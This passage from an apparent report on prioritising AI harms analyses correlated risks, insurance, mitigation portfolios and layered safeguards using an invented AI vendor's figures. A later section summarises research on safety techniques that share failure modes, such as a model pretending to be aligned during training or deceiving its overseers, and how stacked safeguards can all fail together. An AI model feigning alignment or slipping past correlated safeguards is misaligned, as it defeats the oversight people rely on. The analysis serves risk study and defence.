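For example, suppose three scenarios have the same expected harm and SDs of 10, 8 and 8. The first is independent of the other two, which have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. The variance of the total is 100 + 64 + 64 + 2 × 0.9 × 64 = 343.2, so its SD is about 18.5. The first scenario contributes 100 / 18.5, or 5.4, to this SD, and each of the others contributes (64 + 57.6) / 18.5, or 6.6. The scenario with the largest SD by itself contributes the least. This happens whenever the correlation between the other two is above about 0.56.

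Contributions are a less reliable guide to the effect of eliminating a scenario completely. If the correlation in this example were 0.4, the first scenario would contribute most, but eliminating either of the others would lower the total SD more. This is because the contribution formula splits the covariance of the two smaller scenarios equally between them, while eliminating one removes all of it.

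In the invented case, suppose that leaks and deletions each have a correlation of 0.1 across customers, and the same correlation with each other, because they share faults in the permission layer. The shares are then:

| Scenario | Share of expected harm | Share of SD if everything is independent | Share of SD if B and C share faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong advice | 42% | 16% | 0.1% |
| B: data leak | 33% | 54% | 57% |
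| C: faulty deletion | 25% | 30% | 43% |

Wrong advice causes the most harm on average but has almost no effect on how much harm occurs in a bad year. Deletions cause the least harm on average, yet they account for almost half of the variability.

The vendor can divide CVaR among the scenarios in a similar way, by averaging each scenario's harm over the years when the *total* is worst. If one faulty update causes a leak and a deletion at every customer in 1% of years, B contributes $80m, C $60m and A about $1.0m. A averages $1.4m in its own worst years, but those rarely coincide with the update.

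### Evidence from AI systems

No published study appears to have measured this kind of rank change in real AI deployments. To do so, researchers would have to rank the harms separately, estimate how they occur together, and rank them again.

The closest evidence comes from *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, which used simulated financial markets to compare AI traders with "noise traders" that buy and sell at random. When the AI traders received ordinary, mixed market commentary, they kept prices closer to the asset's true value than the noise traders did. But when every AI trader received commentary claiming that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high, the average pricing error in all-AI markets rose to five to seven times that of the noise traders.

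The misleading commentary changed the AI traders' individual accuracy as well as their correlation. With ordinary commentary, every AI order moved the price in the right direction, but with misleading commentary only 42% to 68% did, depending on the model. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the reversal came from correlation. It also ranks kinds of trader, not hazard scenarios.

Another experiment in the study isolates correlation better. Seven models responded to 64 market situations, and the researchers removed the part of each response that the gap between price and true value could explain. Averaging over more models reduced the variance of what remained, but the variance couldn't fall below about half that of a single model. If the models had been independent, it would have kept falling towards zero. Testing each model separately wouldn't have revealed this correlation.

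### The case for counting every victim equally

The thresholds show where the order changes, but the vendor still has to choose λ. The simplest choice is zero, which makes a harm count the same whether it happens alone or alongside 999 others.

Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, tests this view with three risks to a group of 1,000 people. Under each risk, every person has a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying in a year, so the expected number of deaths is one.

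| How the risk arises | Chance that anyone dies | SD of the number of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Each person has a separate 1-in-1,000 chance | 63% | 1.0 |
| A 10% chance that everyone faces a 1-in-100 risk | 10% | 3.2 |
| A 1-in-1,000 chance that everyone dies | 0.1% | 32 |

If people care only about their own survival, and nobody else would pay to protect them, each should be willing to pay the same amount to remove any of the three risks. A cost-benefit analysis would then treat the risks as equally urgent. Lichtenstein and colleagues, whom Linnerooth-Buyer quotes, also make the moral argument that officials should save as many lives as possible, which means ignoring how the deaths are grouped.

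This argument is powerful because giving extra weight to disasters also harms people. Suppose the vendor can afford to eliminate either wrong advice or leaks, and it chooses leaks because of the penalty on SD. Expected harm is then $0.2m a year higher than if it had eliminated wrong advice. The customers who suffer the additional harm could reasonably ask why their losses matter less because they happen one at a time.

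But people care about more than their own chance of survival. Rheinberger and Treich recount an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a family of four must fly and one of four available planes is defective. Each person's chance of survival is the same whether they fly together or separately, but flying together almost eliminates the chance that some will have to mourn the others. The US President and Vice President, however, avoid travelling together because the country needs one of them to survive. Whether grouping is better or worse therefore depends on more than the number of deaths.

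Linnerooth-Buyer also separates two reasons for disliking shared risks. The first is an aversion to large numbers of deaths, which critics can say amounts to valuing lives more when many are lost together. The second is an aversion to one event deciding everybody's fate, with little chance for anyone to influence it. Linnerooth-Buyer suggests that the second may be easier to defend ethically, although economists often call it irrational.

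The second reason could apply to the invented vendor's customers. A customer who sets its permissions carelessly has some control over its risk of a leak, but a customer hit by the vendor's faulty update has none. But a penalty on SD is a crude way to account for control, because customers harmed by the vendor's mistake have no control over it, whether it harms one of them or 1,000.

### The case for extra weight on catastrophes

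Sunstein, whom Rheinberger and Treich discuss, compares three environmental problems that each cause 200 expected deaths. The first is certain to kill 200 people, the second has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million. Sunstein would address the third problem first, because losing about two-thirds of the US population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people.

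This argument is convincing for a disaster of that size, since the survivors would also lose hospitals, government and food supplies. But it mainly supports including those consequences in the expected harm. Once an analyst has done that, adding a large λ for the same reason would count them twice. The argument also gives little support for a penalty on 1,000 data leaks, since customers could still get help from outside afterwards.

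Another approach is to treat the social cost of an accident that kills *N* people as proportional to *N*^α, with α above 1. If α is 1.1, one accident that kills 1,000 people counts as much as about 2,000 separate deaths, and if α is 2, it counts as much as a million. *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (Slovic and colleagues, 1984) argues that no function of the number of deaths is well enough justified, partly because accidents are signals of future trouble. A small leak that exposes a fault in every copy of a model, for example, could be more worrying than a larger leak caused by one customer's mistake. The vendor should respond to the small leak by updating its estimate of future leaks, which a fixed α wouldn't do.

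Extra weight for catastrophes can also conflict with fairness, as Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). Suppose one person has a 20% chance of dying and another has none. Giving each an independent 10% chance is fairer and keeps the expected number of deaths the same. But it raises the chance that both die from zero to 1%, and the chance that nobody dies from 80% to 81%. So anyone who prefers the fairer arrangement accepts a slightly more catastrophic one.

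Surveys don't settle which consideration people think is more important. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982) reports that a majority preferred avoiding catastrophe to sharing risk equally. Most later studies found the opposite. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 survey results on risks to life, of which 13 show that people accept the more catastrophic option, three show aversion to it, and three are mixed.

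These results are weak evidence for a negative λ. Many of the surveys ask people to choose between certain deaths and a gamble, and respondents may choose the gamble because it offers a chance that nobody dies. Answers also depend on the wording. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, 78% chose the gamble when the question described deaths, but 72% chose the certain option when it described the same outcomes as lives saved. The questions are hypothetical, and most involve fewer than 1,000 people.

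Safety regulators sometimes give large accidents extra weight by using a criterion *FN-line*, which sets the highest tolerable frequency, F, of accidents that kill N or more people. The limit gets stricter as N rises. In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) argue that such limits are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions.

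For example, suppose a regulator tolerates accidents with at least 10 deaths once in 1,000 years, at least 100 deaths once in 10,000 years, and at least 1,000 deaths once in 100,000 years. A system that kills exactly 10 people once in 900 years fails, while a system exactly at all three limits passes, even though the second system causes about two and a half times as many expected deaths and can kill 1,000 people at once.

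Evans and Verlander would instead assign a level of harm to accidents of each size and minimise the average harm. This avoids the inconsistency, but whoever sets the levels must say how much worse they think a large accident is. The invented vendor could do the same by estimating the total harm from 10, 100 and 1,000 leaks in one year. It might then not need a separate λ.

### Why insurers fear simultaneous claims

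Insurers penalise correlation for the more practical reason that they must have enough money to pay all the claims in a bad year. They can use this requirement to calculate λ. Suppose an insurer holds enough capital to cover the average of the worst 1% of years, and its investors want a 10% annual return on that capital. If losses are roughly bell-shaped, it needs about $2.70 above expected losses for each dollar of SD. Holding that capital costs about 27 cents a year, so λ is 0.27. With this λ, leaks overtake wrong advice at a correlation of about 0.011. If all leaks happened together, the insurer would need about $80m, and holding it would cost about $8m a year, ten times the expected harm.

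Insurers treat shared failures differently from isolated ones. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public materials. They found that eight products advertise cover for hallucination (when a model makes things up), which they judged to meet all six of their criteria for insurability. They judged that dependence on a few model providers fails three of the criteria, because losses would not be independent, the maximum loss has no clear limit, and few customers could afford the premium. None of the products publicly offers cover for losses that build up across many policyholders.

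However, the same kind of failure can be correlated in some cases and nearly independent in others. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from a US think tank, gives a hallucinated pattern of medical diagnoses as an example of a defect that could affect every company using a model. Occasional invented facts may be nearly independent across customers, while errors built into the model are correlated, so an insurer would need to know which kind of hallucination it was covering.

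For now, insurers mostly avoid shared losses instead of pricing them. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), they mainly do this by excluding large failures at model providers and limiting payouts to tens of millions of dollars. The paper recommends keeping such exclusions until insurers can model the risk. It also reports that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, but that nobody systematically tracks how many AI agents depend on the same providers, cloud services and tools. Without that information, insurers can do little more than guess the correlation.

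Exclusions are spreading in ordinary business insurance too. CSIS cites a news report that US state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages. Some of these exclusions cover almost any use of AI, so insurers' fear of correlated losses can't explain all of them. CSIS puts more emphasis on insurers' inability to see how customers use AI.

For the largest shared losses, CSIS wants Congress to prepare a government backstop like those for nuclear accidents and terrorism. Leung and colleagues expect private arrangements to come first, such as using more than one model provider or forming mutual insurance pools. Catastrophe bonds, which pass extreme losses to investors, would need an agreed trigger for payment, and a provider's outage might not match customers' losses closely enough to be that trigger.

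Insurers' caution is reasonable, but it doesn't measure harm to society. A government can spread a loss over many more people, so a bad year may cost it less than an insurer. Leung and colleagues also cite a companion study of 3,054 AI incidents, which found little relation between how widely insurers cover a threat and how often it occurs. Seven insurance products covered gradual declines in model performance, which caused none of the recorded incidents, while three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

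A vendor's own fear of bankruptcy can also be a poor guide to ranking harms, because its contracts may shift losses to customers. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Suppose the invented vendor had a similar cap of $30,000 per customer. If every customer had a leak, the vendor would pay $30m and the customers would bear the other $50m. If the vendor ranked harms by its own losses, it would underestimate both the average harm from leaks and the damage in the worst year.

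### Repeated harm to the same people

A person can also suffer several harms because different organisations rely on similar systems. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) explains that the philosopher Kathleen Creel and colleagues object to widespread use of one hiring algorithm on these grounds. Creel argues that people whom every firm screens out could reasonably reject the system if an alternative with little downside would spread the exclusion more evenly. For example, each firm could add some randomness to its decisions.

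Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared algorithm needn't leave more people without work. If two firms share a ranking, the second hires the runner-up. Peng and Garg, whose work they discuss, show that if the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of candidates end up jobless whether or not firms share an algorithm. A shared algorithm can also benefit applicants. In the hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, applicants hired under a shared model got jobs they ranked higher.

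Separate algorithms can also keep excluding the same person. Suppose two firms' algorithms rank three candidates in opposite orders and each firm hires its top candidate. The middle candidate gets no job. If both algorithms reverse their rankings the next year, the same candidate is rejected again.

These replies work well for jobs, because one applicant's rejection leaves a place for another. They don't apply to most of the invented vendor's harms, such as leaks, because harm to one customer doesn't protect another.

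For harms like these, correlation changes how many people suffer and how much each of them suffers. Suppose two systems each harm 10 out of every 100 people. If the harms are independent, about 18 people suffer one harm and one person suffers both. If the same people are always affected, 10 suffer both. There are 20 harms in each case, but the second case is worse if a second harm does more damage than the first, or if it is unfair to put the whole burden on the same people.

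Correlation between harms at the same customer can change the vendor's priorities even when different customers are independent. Suppose every customer can survive losses of up to $100,000 in a year. A customer would survive a leak ($80,000) or a deletion ($60,000), but both in the same year would bankrupt it and cause another $300,000 of harm to its staff and suppliers. If leaks and deletions are independent, this happens to one customer about every ten years. If their correlation is 0.5, it happens to about five customers a year, which adds about $1.5m a year to expected harm.

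Preventing either the leaks or the deletions would prevent those bankruptcies. Eliminating leaks would avoid $2.3m of expected harm a year, eliminating deletions $2.1m, and eliminating wrong advice still $1.0m, so the order becomes B, C, A. A penalty on the SD of the direct losses would barely reflect this problem, because that SD rises only from $0.34m to $0.41m. To find it, the vendor has to total each customer's losses before adding them across customers.

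## Choosing mitigations when they share causes or fail together

The vendor can't choose mitigations from a ranking of harms alone, because one mitigation can reduce several harms and two mitigations can reduce the same one. In the invented case, wrong advice (A) ranks first by expected harm at $1.0m a year, followed by data leaks (B) at $0.8m and faulty deletions (C) at $0.6m. Suppose one project would eliminate wrong advice, and another would repair the permission layer, preventing 80% of both leaks and deletions. The first project would save $1.0m a year, and the second would save 80% of $1.4m, or $1.12m. If they cost the same, the vendor should start with the repair, even if it cares only about expected harm.

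This result doesn't depend on whether leaks and deletions tend to happen together. But if the vendor counted the repair's savings separately for each harm, it would get $0.64m and $0.48m, both below $1.0m, and might rank the repair last.

### Adding costs

Comparing costs and benefits requires an estimate of the risk before and after a mitigation, as Ayyub, McGill and Kaminskiy argue in *Critical Asset and Portfolio Risk Analysis* (2007), a framework for protecting infrastructure from attacks and natural disasters. A hazard ranking covers only the risk before mitigation. The three authors also point out that a mitigation can make harmful events rarer or limit the damage. Backups, for example, wouldn't prevent a faulty deletion, but they could greatly reduce the loss.

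Suppose the advice project and the repair each cost $300,000 a year. The repair then saves $3.73 per dollar spent and the advice project $3.33. If the repair cost $400,000 instead, it would save only $2.80 per dollar, but its savings minus its cost would still be slightly higher, at $720,000 against $700,000 for the advice project. The repair would then be the better choice unless the vendor could save more than $120,000 by spending the extra $100,000 elsewhere.

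### Why separate scores can pick the wrong set

Organisations often give each mitigation a priority score and then work down the list until the money runs out. Cox found that this method conflicts with choosing the best set of mitigations when their benefits are uncertain and correlated, which Cox says is common in practice. The best set is the one with the highest expected utility, which can include caution about risk. The criticism covers scoring systems used for terrorism, environmental hazards and software vulnerabilities, among others.

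Suppose a company has had a series of leaks and thinks there is a 60% chance that the permission layer is to blame and a 40% chance that the model is. Fixes 1 and 2 repair different parts of the permission layer, and each saves $10m if that layer is to blame. Fix 3 retrains the model and saves $10m if the model is to blame. The company can afford two of the three fixes.

| Pair | Saving if the permission layer is to blame (60%) | Saving if the model is to blame (40%) | Average saving | Average square root of the saving |
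|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes 1 and 2 | $20m | $0 | $12m | 2.68 |
| Fixes 1 and 3 | $10m | $10m | $10m | 3.16 |

Ranking fixes by average savings would select fixes 1 and 2, which save $6m each on average, compared with $4m for fix 3. That choice is right for a company that cares only about the average. But a cautious company might value savings by their square root, so that saving $40m is only twice as good as saving $10m. It would prefer fixes 1 and 3, and would value the uncertain savings from fixes 1 and 2 only as much as a certain saving of $7.2m.

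Adjusting each fix's score for caution doesn't help, because the value of fix 3 comes from what it adds to fix 1, and a separate score can't include that. Fixes 1 and 2 have the same chance of the same saving, so they get the same score, and any sensible score ranks them above fix 3, which has a lower chance of that saving. A score that ranked fix 3 first would produce the right pair, but it would also lead the company to choose fix 3 if it could afford only one, when even the cautious company would prefer fix 1.

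The square-root calculation assumes that the company should be cautious about savings, but the company presumably wants to avoid harm. The choice is the same either way if the leaks would cost $30m whichever part is to blame. Fixes 1 and 2 would leave either $10m or $30m of harm, and fixes 1 and 3 would always leave $20m. But suppose the leaks would cost $30m if the permission layer is to blame and only $10m if the model is. Fixes 1 and 2 are then the safer choice, even though their savings are unpredictable, because they leave $10m of harm in both cases, while fixes 1 and 3 leave either $20m or nothing.

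Keisler and Linkov (2011), in *Managing a portfolio of risks*, explain why unpredictable benefits, which a research manager dislikes in projects, can be useful in mitigations. A mitigation, like insurance, helps only when something would otherwise have gone wrong, so a set of mitigations that prevents much more harm in some cases than in others can make the remaining harm less variable.

### Comparing sets of mitigations

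Keisler and Linkov recommend managing risks together if the best decision about one could change because of decisions or events that affect another. For the invented vendor, the steps could be:

1. Decide which harms and which budget to include.
2. List the possible mitigations, including some that only limit the damage.
3. Estimate what each would save by itself, then look for combinations whose savings overlap or depend on each other.
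4. Decide whether to judge the results by expected harm alone or to add a penalty for bad years.
5. Compare all the sets that fit the budget.

Suppose the vendor has three options:

| Mitigation | Effect | Cost per year | Saving by itself | Saving per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak filter | Blocks half of leaks | $0.1m | $0.40m | $4.00 |
| Permission repair | Prevents 80% of leaks and deletions | $0.3m | $1.12m | $3.73 |
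| Advice checks | Eliminate wrong advice | $0.3m | $1.00m | $3.33 |

With $0.4m to spend, ranking by savings per dollar selects the filter and the repair, which appear to save $1.52m together. But the repair leaves only $0.16m of harm from leaks. If the filter blocks half of that, it adds $0.08m, and the pair saves $1.20m. The filter and the advice checks together cost the same as the first pair and save $1.40m, because their savings don't overlap. The first pair would save only $1.28m even if the filter caught every leak that got past the repair.

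The best set changes in a surprising way as the budget grows:

| Budget per year | Best set | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| $0.1m | Filter | $0.40m |
| $0.3m | Repair | $1.12m |
| $0.4m | Filter and advice checks | $1.40m |
| $0.6m | Repair and advice checks | $2.12m |
| $0.7m | All three | $2.20m |

The filter is the best choice with the smallest budget, drops out at $0.3m, returns at $0.4m and drops out again at $0.6m, a sequence no fixed list could produce. Unlike the cautious company example, this one involves only expected harm, so overlapping savings matter even to a vendor that doesn't mind bad years.

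Ten mitigations can form 1,024 sets, and 20 can form about a million. A computer can easily compare a million sets, but nobody can estimate a million joint effects by hand. Many mitigations don't interact, so a team with ten options could check the 45 pairs, mark the few that affect the same harm or rely on the same component, and add the individual reductions in harm for the rest.

### When a list is good enough

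According to Keisler and Linkov, ranking projects by value per dollar can work well if they interact only by competing for money. In their simplest case, each project also reduces one risk, and the aim is to minimise expected loss.

A list ranked by saving per dollar can still lead to the wrong choice if the projects are large compared with the budget. Suppose the budget is $1.0m. One project costs $0.6m and saves $1.8m, and two others cost $0.5m each and save $1.4m each. The first has the highest saving per dollar, but funding it leaves too little for either of the others. Funding those two instead would save $2.8m. This problem mostly disappears when a budget covers dozens of small projects.

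If savings overlap, the vendor can improve the list with little effort by recalculating it after each choice. With $0.4m, it would choose the filter first. The repair would then save only another $0.80m, or $2.67 per dollar spent, so the vendor would correctly choose the advice checks next.

Recalculating doesn't help when mitigations are valuable only together. This can happen with attackers because, as Ayyub and colleagues note, human adversaries adapt to countermeasures. Suppose attackers cause $1m of harm a year through two routes, and those blocked from one switch to the other. Blocking only one route saves nothing, but blocking both saves $1m a year. A vendor that added one mitigation at a time would never fund the first, so for attacks it should evaluate each plausible group of defences as a single option.

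### Limiting how far one failure spreads

Some mitigations barely reduce average harm but greatly reduce the harm in the worst years. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that a faulty permission update causes a leak and a deletion at every customer, at a cost of $140m. Suppose also that the vendor's 1% rates for leaks and deletions already include those events. The vendor could release each update to ten customers first and wait before releasing it to the other 990. If it noticed the fault before the wider release, the faulty update would cost $1.4m.

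This staged release would save about $0.14m a year on average. If it cost $0.1m, it would save $1.40 per dollar spent, far less than any of the three mitigations in the table. But it would lower the SD of the vendor's total yearly harm from about $4.4m to $0.33m, while eliminating wrong advice would leave the SD almost unchanged. If the vendor considers a dollar of SD to be as bad as five cents of expected harm, staged release is already slightly better value than the advice checks.

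So correlation can change which mitigation to choose first, even when no mitigation makes the original fault less likely. But staged release doesn't help if the fault stays hidden until every customer has the update.

### Safeguards that fail together

Using two safeguards instead of one is a common way to reduce risk, but its value depends heavily on whether they miss the same things. If each safeguard misses a share *p* of dangerous requests, and their misses have a correlation *ρ*, then:

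Chance that both miss = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful cases. Together they miss 1% if their failures are independent and 5.5% if the correlation between their failures is 0.5. Adding the second safeguard stops 90% of the cases the first one misses if failures are independent, but only 45% at that correlation.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example. Suppose ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If their failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in 10 billion times. If their failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail together 10% of the time, and the last nine would add no protection beyond the first. Dung and Mai conclude that a safeguard that fails in different circumstances from the others can deserve priority even if it is less reliable.

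The formula shows how much reliability one could give up to get an independent safeguard. In the example with two safeguards, an independent second safeguard could miss up to 55% of dangerous requests and still be at least as useful as the correlated one that misses 10%. A buyer who compared only the separate miss rates would almost certainly choose the correlated one, even when the independent one would be more useful.

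Dung and Mai also examined whether seven ways of making AI systems safe share *failure modes*, which are conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. They considered seven such conditions:

| Technique | How it works | Failure modes out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training rewards the better ones | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers using written principles | 6 |
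| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A less capable supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers alter internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, then trains them on the result | 2 |

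The first three techniques share five failure modes. For example, all three could fail if a model learned early in training to pretend to be aligned, or if it behaved well in training but badly in new situations. They are also the cheapest to use with current training methods, so a company could easily use all three and get much less protection than it expected. Debate and representation engineering definitely share only one failure mode, dangerous behaviour in new situations. Dung and Mai therefore recommend more research on combining them, but nobody has shown that debate works in a highly capable general-purpose model.

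The table is a useful list of questions, but it is weak evidence about how correlated the techniques are. Its entries are the researchers' judgements, which they call exploratory, and are not entirely consistent with the text. For example, the researchers write in the text that iterated amplification may be prone to deception, but in the table they mark it as not prone.

Safeguards that share a failure mode don't always fail together. Suppose a dangerous condition arises 10% of the time, and each of two safeguards misses 55% of cases when the condition is present and 5% when it is absent. Each then misses 10% of cases overall. If the safeguards are otherwise independent, about 3.3% of cases get past both. The correlation between their misses is 0.25, well below the 1 it would be if they always failed together.

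For ordinary product safeguards, the vendor can measure the overlap directly by giving both safeguards the same 1,000 dangerous requests and counting how many get past both. If each safeguard misses 100, the vendor should expect about ten joint misses if the misses are independent and 55 if their correlation is 0.5. Many companies probably already have these test results but report only each safeguard's miss rate.

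### Importance measures from nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers use *importance measures* to find which components matter most to the total risk. Three of the standard ones are:

- **Birnbaum importance** = risk if the component has failed − risk if it works
- **Fussell–Vesely importance** = share of the total risk that comes from combinations of failures that include the component
- **Risk reduction worth** = current risk / risk if the component never failed

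Suppose a customer permanently loses files if a permission check and the backups both fail, or if an update tool fails and erases everything. The failures are independent, and the total risk of permanent loss is about 0.2% a year.

| Component | Chance of failure | Birnbaum | Fussell–Vesely | Risk reduction worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission check | 10% | 0.01 | 50% | 2 |
| Backups | 1% | 0.1 | 50% | 2 |
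| Update tool | 0.1% | 1 | 50% | 2 |

Making any one of the components perfect would halve the risk, so the last two measures rate them equally. The Birnbaum measure shows the effect of a small improvement. Lowering the update tool's chance of failure by 0.05 percentage points lowers the total risk by 0.05 points, while the same change to the permission check lowers it by only 0.0005 points. The update tool shouldn't necessarily come first, though, because something that already fails only once in 1,000 years may be much harder to improve.

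Ayyub and colleagues recommend reporting importance measures alongside the total risk to show decision-makers where to look for improvements. The costs and benefits of those improvements must still be compared separately.

Like priority scores, these measures apply to one component at a time. Perfecting the permission check and the update tool removes all the risk, but perfecting the check and the backups removes only half, because either of those improvements alone prevents the same accident. All three components have the same Fussell–Vesely importance, so the table doesn't show this difference.

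The measures can also miss a common cause. Suppose the check and the backups both rely on a login service that has a 0.5% chance of failing each year. The total risk is then about 0.7%. Preventing login failures would remove 71% of that risk, while eliminating the permission check's own faults would remove only 14%. Making the backups work without the login service would reduce the risk nearly as much as preventing every login failure, and might be much cheaper.

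### SaferAI's bottlenecks

SaferAI used its cyber risk models to find out which stages of an attack stop attackers most often, and how AI might change this. It measured each stage's share of the overall difficulty as:

Share for a stage = log(chance of success at that stage) / sum of the logs for all stages

Suppose an attack has three stages, and attackers who reach each stage complete it 50%, 80% and 25% of the time, respectively. The whole attack then succeeds 10% of the time. The stages account for about 30%, 10% and 60% of the difficulty, so the third is the main bottleneck.

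SaferAI applied this to a ransomware attack on a small business, using estimates from human experts. Without AI, attackers had more trouble with privilege escalation (gaining greater access rights) than with lateral movement (reaching other computers on the network). With the best AI of late 2025, lateral movement was harder. Gaining initial access was the second-largest bottleneck in both cases, but it became relatively less important with a more capable, hypothetical AI that SaferAI also considered.

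The best place to add a defence may not be the bottleneck. In the three-stage example, halving the chance of success at any stage halves the number of successful attacks, whether the chance falls from 80% to 40% or from 25% to 12.5%. The best stage to defend is therefore the one where halving the chance costs least. It might be the easiest stage for attackers, if companies have neglected simple defences there, or the hardest, if existing defences need only a small improvement. SaferAI likewise says defenders might choose either, depending on their circumstances.

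### Which factors AI makes worse

SaferAI also calculated *Shapley values*, which divide an increase in risk among the factors that caused it. The method adds the factors in every possible order and averages how much each one contributes.

For example, suppose attacks cause $100m of damage a year, and AI doubles the number of attackers and quadruples their chance of success. Damage rises to $800m. Doubling the number of attackers adds $100m if it happens first and $400m if it happens second. Its Shapley value is the average, $250m, and the value for the chance of success is $450m. Murray and colleagues used logarithms of the damage instead, so the order doesn't matter. Each factor's contribution is then the logarithm of how many times larger it became. The number of attackers accounts for 33% of the increase in log damage, and the chance of success accounts for 67%.

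To estimate what a mitigation would save, an analyst should recalculate the damage with that defence in place instead of multiplying the increase by the factor's Shapley share. Cancelling only the increase in attackers would cut damage from $800m to $400m, saving $400m. Cancelling only the increase in their success would cut it from $800m to $200m, saving $600m. These savings add up to more than the whole increase because the factors multiply each other, so the Shapley percentages don't show what each mitigation would save.

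In the ransomware scenario, privilege escalation accounted for much of the increase in attackers' success with late-2025 AI, while lateral movement contributed little. With the hypothetical AI, the contributions were more even. This fits with AI having made privilege escalation easier, which left lateral movement as a larger bottleneck.

Murray and colleagues found no factor that was consistently the main source of the increase across all nine scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The reasons in the AI estimators' output were that more attempts would raise the chance of arrest and that attackers lacked the infrastructure. The most influential stages of an attack tended to be initial access, running malicious code, privilege escalation, lateral movement and the final damage. But the pattern varied, and AI sometimes appeared to make initial access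 harder.

These results are a weak basis for choosing between specific defences, because most of them rely on the AI estimators, whose narrow ranges may explain some of the apparent decreases. They are more useful for showing that priorities can change as AI improves. If a company needs 18 months to install a new defence, it should estimate what attackers will be able to do by then. Otherwise, it could choose a defence for today's bottleneck and finish installing it after AI has made that stage easy.

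## Testing whether the priorities hold up

A ranking depends on choices that an equally careful analyst might have made differently. A robustness test changes those choices and checks whether the top priorities stay the same. The steps are:

1. State the decision that the ranking is for, such as which two harms to work on this year, and the smallest difference in harm that would matter.
2. Vary the estimates across the range that the evidence allows.
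3. Vary the weights, and try at least one other aggregation rule.
4. Redraw the scenario boundaries by splitting some scenarios and merging others.
5. Vary how strongly the harms occur together.
6. Record how often each item stays among the top few.
7. If the order within a group of items isn't settled, report them as a group.

The analyst should also vary several inputs at once. In the invented case, data leaks (B, $0.8m a year) overtake wrong advice (A, $1.0m) only if B's score rises by more than 25%. Neither a 15% higher estimate nor a 10% higher weight is enough alone, but together they raise the score by 26.5%.

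### Uncertain estimates

Suppose the vendor treats its figures as medians, so each true value is equally likely to be higher or lower. Suppose also that each estimate has a *log-SD* of 0.7, meaning the logarithm of the true value has an SD of 0.7. The true value then has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of two of the median, and about a 95% chance of being within a factor of four.

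The chance that B is truly larger than A is:

P(B > A) = Φ(−ln(1.0 / 0.8) / s), where s = 0.7 × √(2(1 − r))

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z, and *r* is the correlation between the errors in the two estimates. If the errors are independent, *s* is 0.99 and the chance is 41%. If *r* is 0.8, *s* is 0.44 and the chance is 31%.

This correlation is different from the one between harms. Leaks and wrong advice could happen independently, but the vendor could still overestimate both by overestimating how many requests customers send.

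Adding faulty deletions (C, $0.6m) with the same uncertainty gives these results:

| Scenario | Largest harm, independent errors | In the top two, independent errors | Largest harm, errors correlated at 0.8 | In the top two, errors correlated at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong advice | 48% | 80% | 65% | 92% |
| B: data leak | 33% | 70% | 28% | 77% |
| C: faulty deletion | 19% | 50% | 7% | 31% |

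With independent errors, A is probably not the largest harm, and C has an even chance of being in the top two. The vendor should still start with A if it can eliminate only one harm and has to decide now, because A's average is the highest. If it could find out whether A or B was larger before choosing, it would prevent an average of about $0.32m more harm a year with independent errors, and about $0.10m more with correlated ones. A $200,000 study could easily be worthwhile in the first case but would take two years to pay for itself in the second.

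Unequal uncertainty can also change the order. If B's log-SD were 1.0 instead of 0.7, its expected harm would be about $1.32m, above A's $1.28m. B would then rank first on that measure, even though A would still be more likely to be the larger harm.

An analyst can find out which estimate to improve by checking how much the range of possible totals would change if one input were known. Murray and colleagues did this for their nine cyber risk models and found that all four factors in the damage formula contributed similarly to the uncertainty. In their methodology, they had expected quantities such as the number of attackers to deserve more attention at first because, unlike probabilities, these quantities have no upper limit. The uncertainty also grew with AI capability in almost every model, so a ranking of future risks would probably be less certain than one of current risks.

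### Errors that all the estimates share

An error that multiplies every estimate by the same amount doesn't change their order. If the vendor's customers send three times as many requests as it thought, and each harm grows in proportion, the three harms become $3.0m, $2.4m and $1.8m. The ranking is still right, but the total is $7.2m instead of $2.4m.

The formula for the variance of a difference shows why:

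Variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The formula for the variance of a sum adds the last term instead of subtracting it. Shared errors therefore make totals less certain, even though they make comparisons more certain. If the three estimates in the example had perfectly correlated errors, A would always rank first, but the 95% interval for the total would run from about $0.6m to $9.5m.

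The total harm matters for deciding whether to act at all. Checks that eliminate wrong advice cost $0.3m a year and appear to save $1.0m. If every harm estimate is four times too high, the checks save only $0.25m and aren't worth buying, even though wrong advice is still the largest harm.

Shared errors can change the order if they affect some scenarios more than others. For example, an AI judge that misses subtle leaks but recognises wrong advice would make B look too small. A second AI judge may not help if it makes the same mistakes. The vendor should therefore list what each estimate relies on, such as a usage log or a judge, and vary each shared input in all the scenarios that use it at the same time. Varying every row separately would make the order look less certain than it is and the total more certain.

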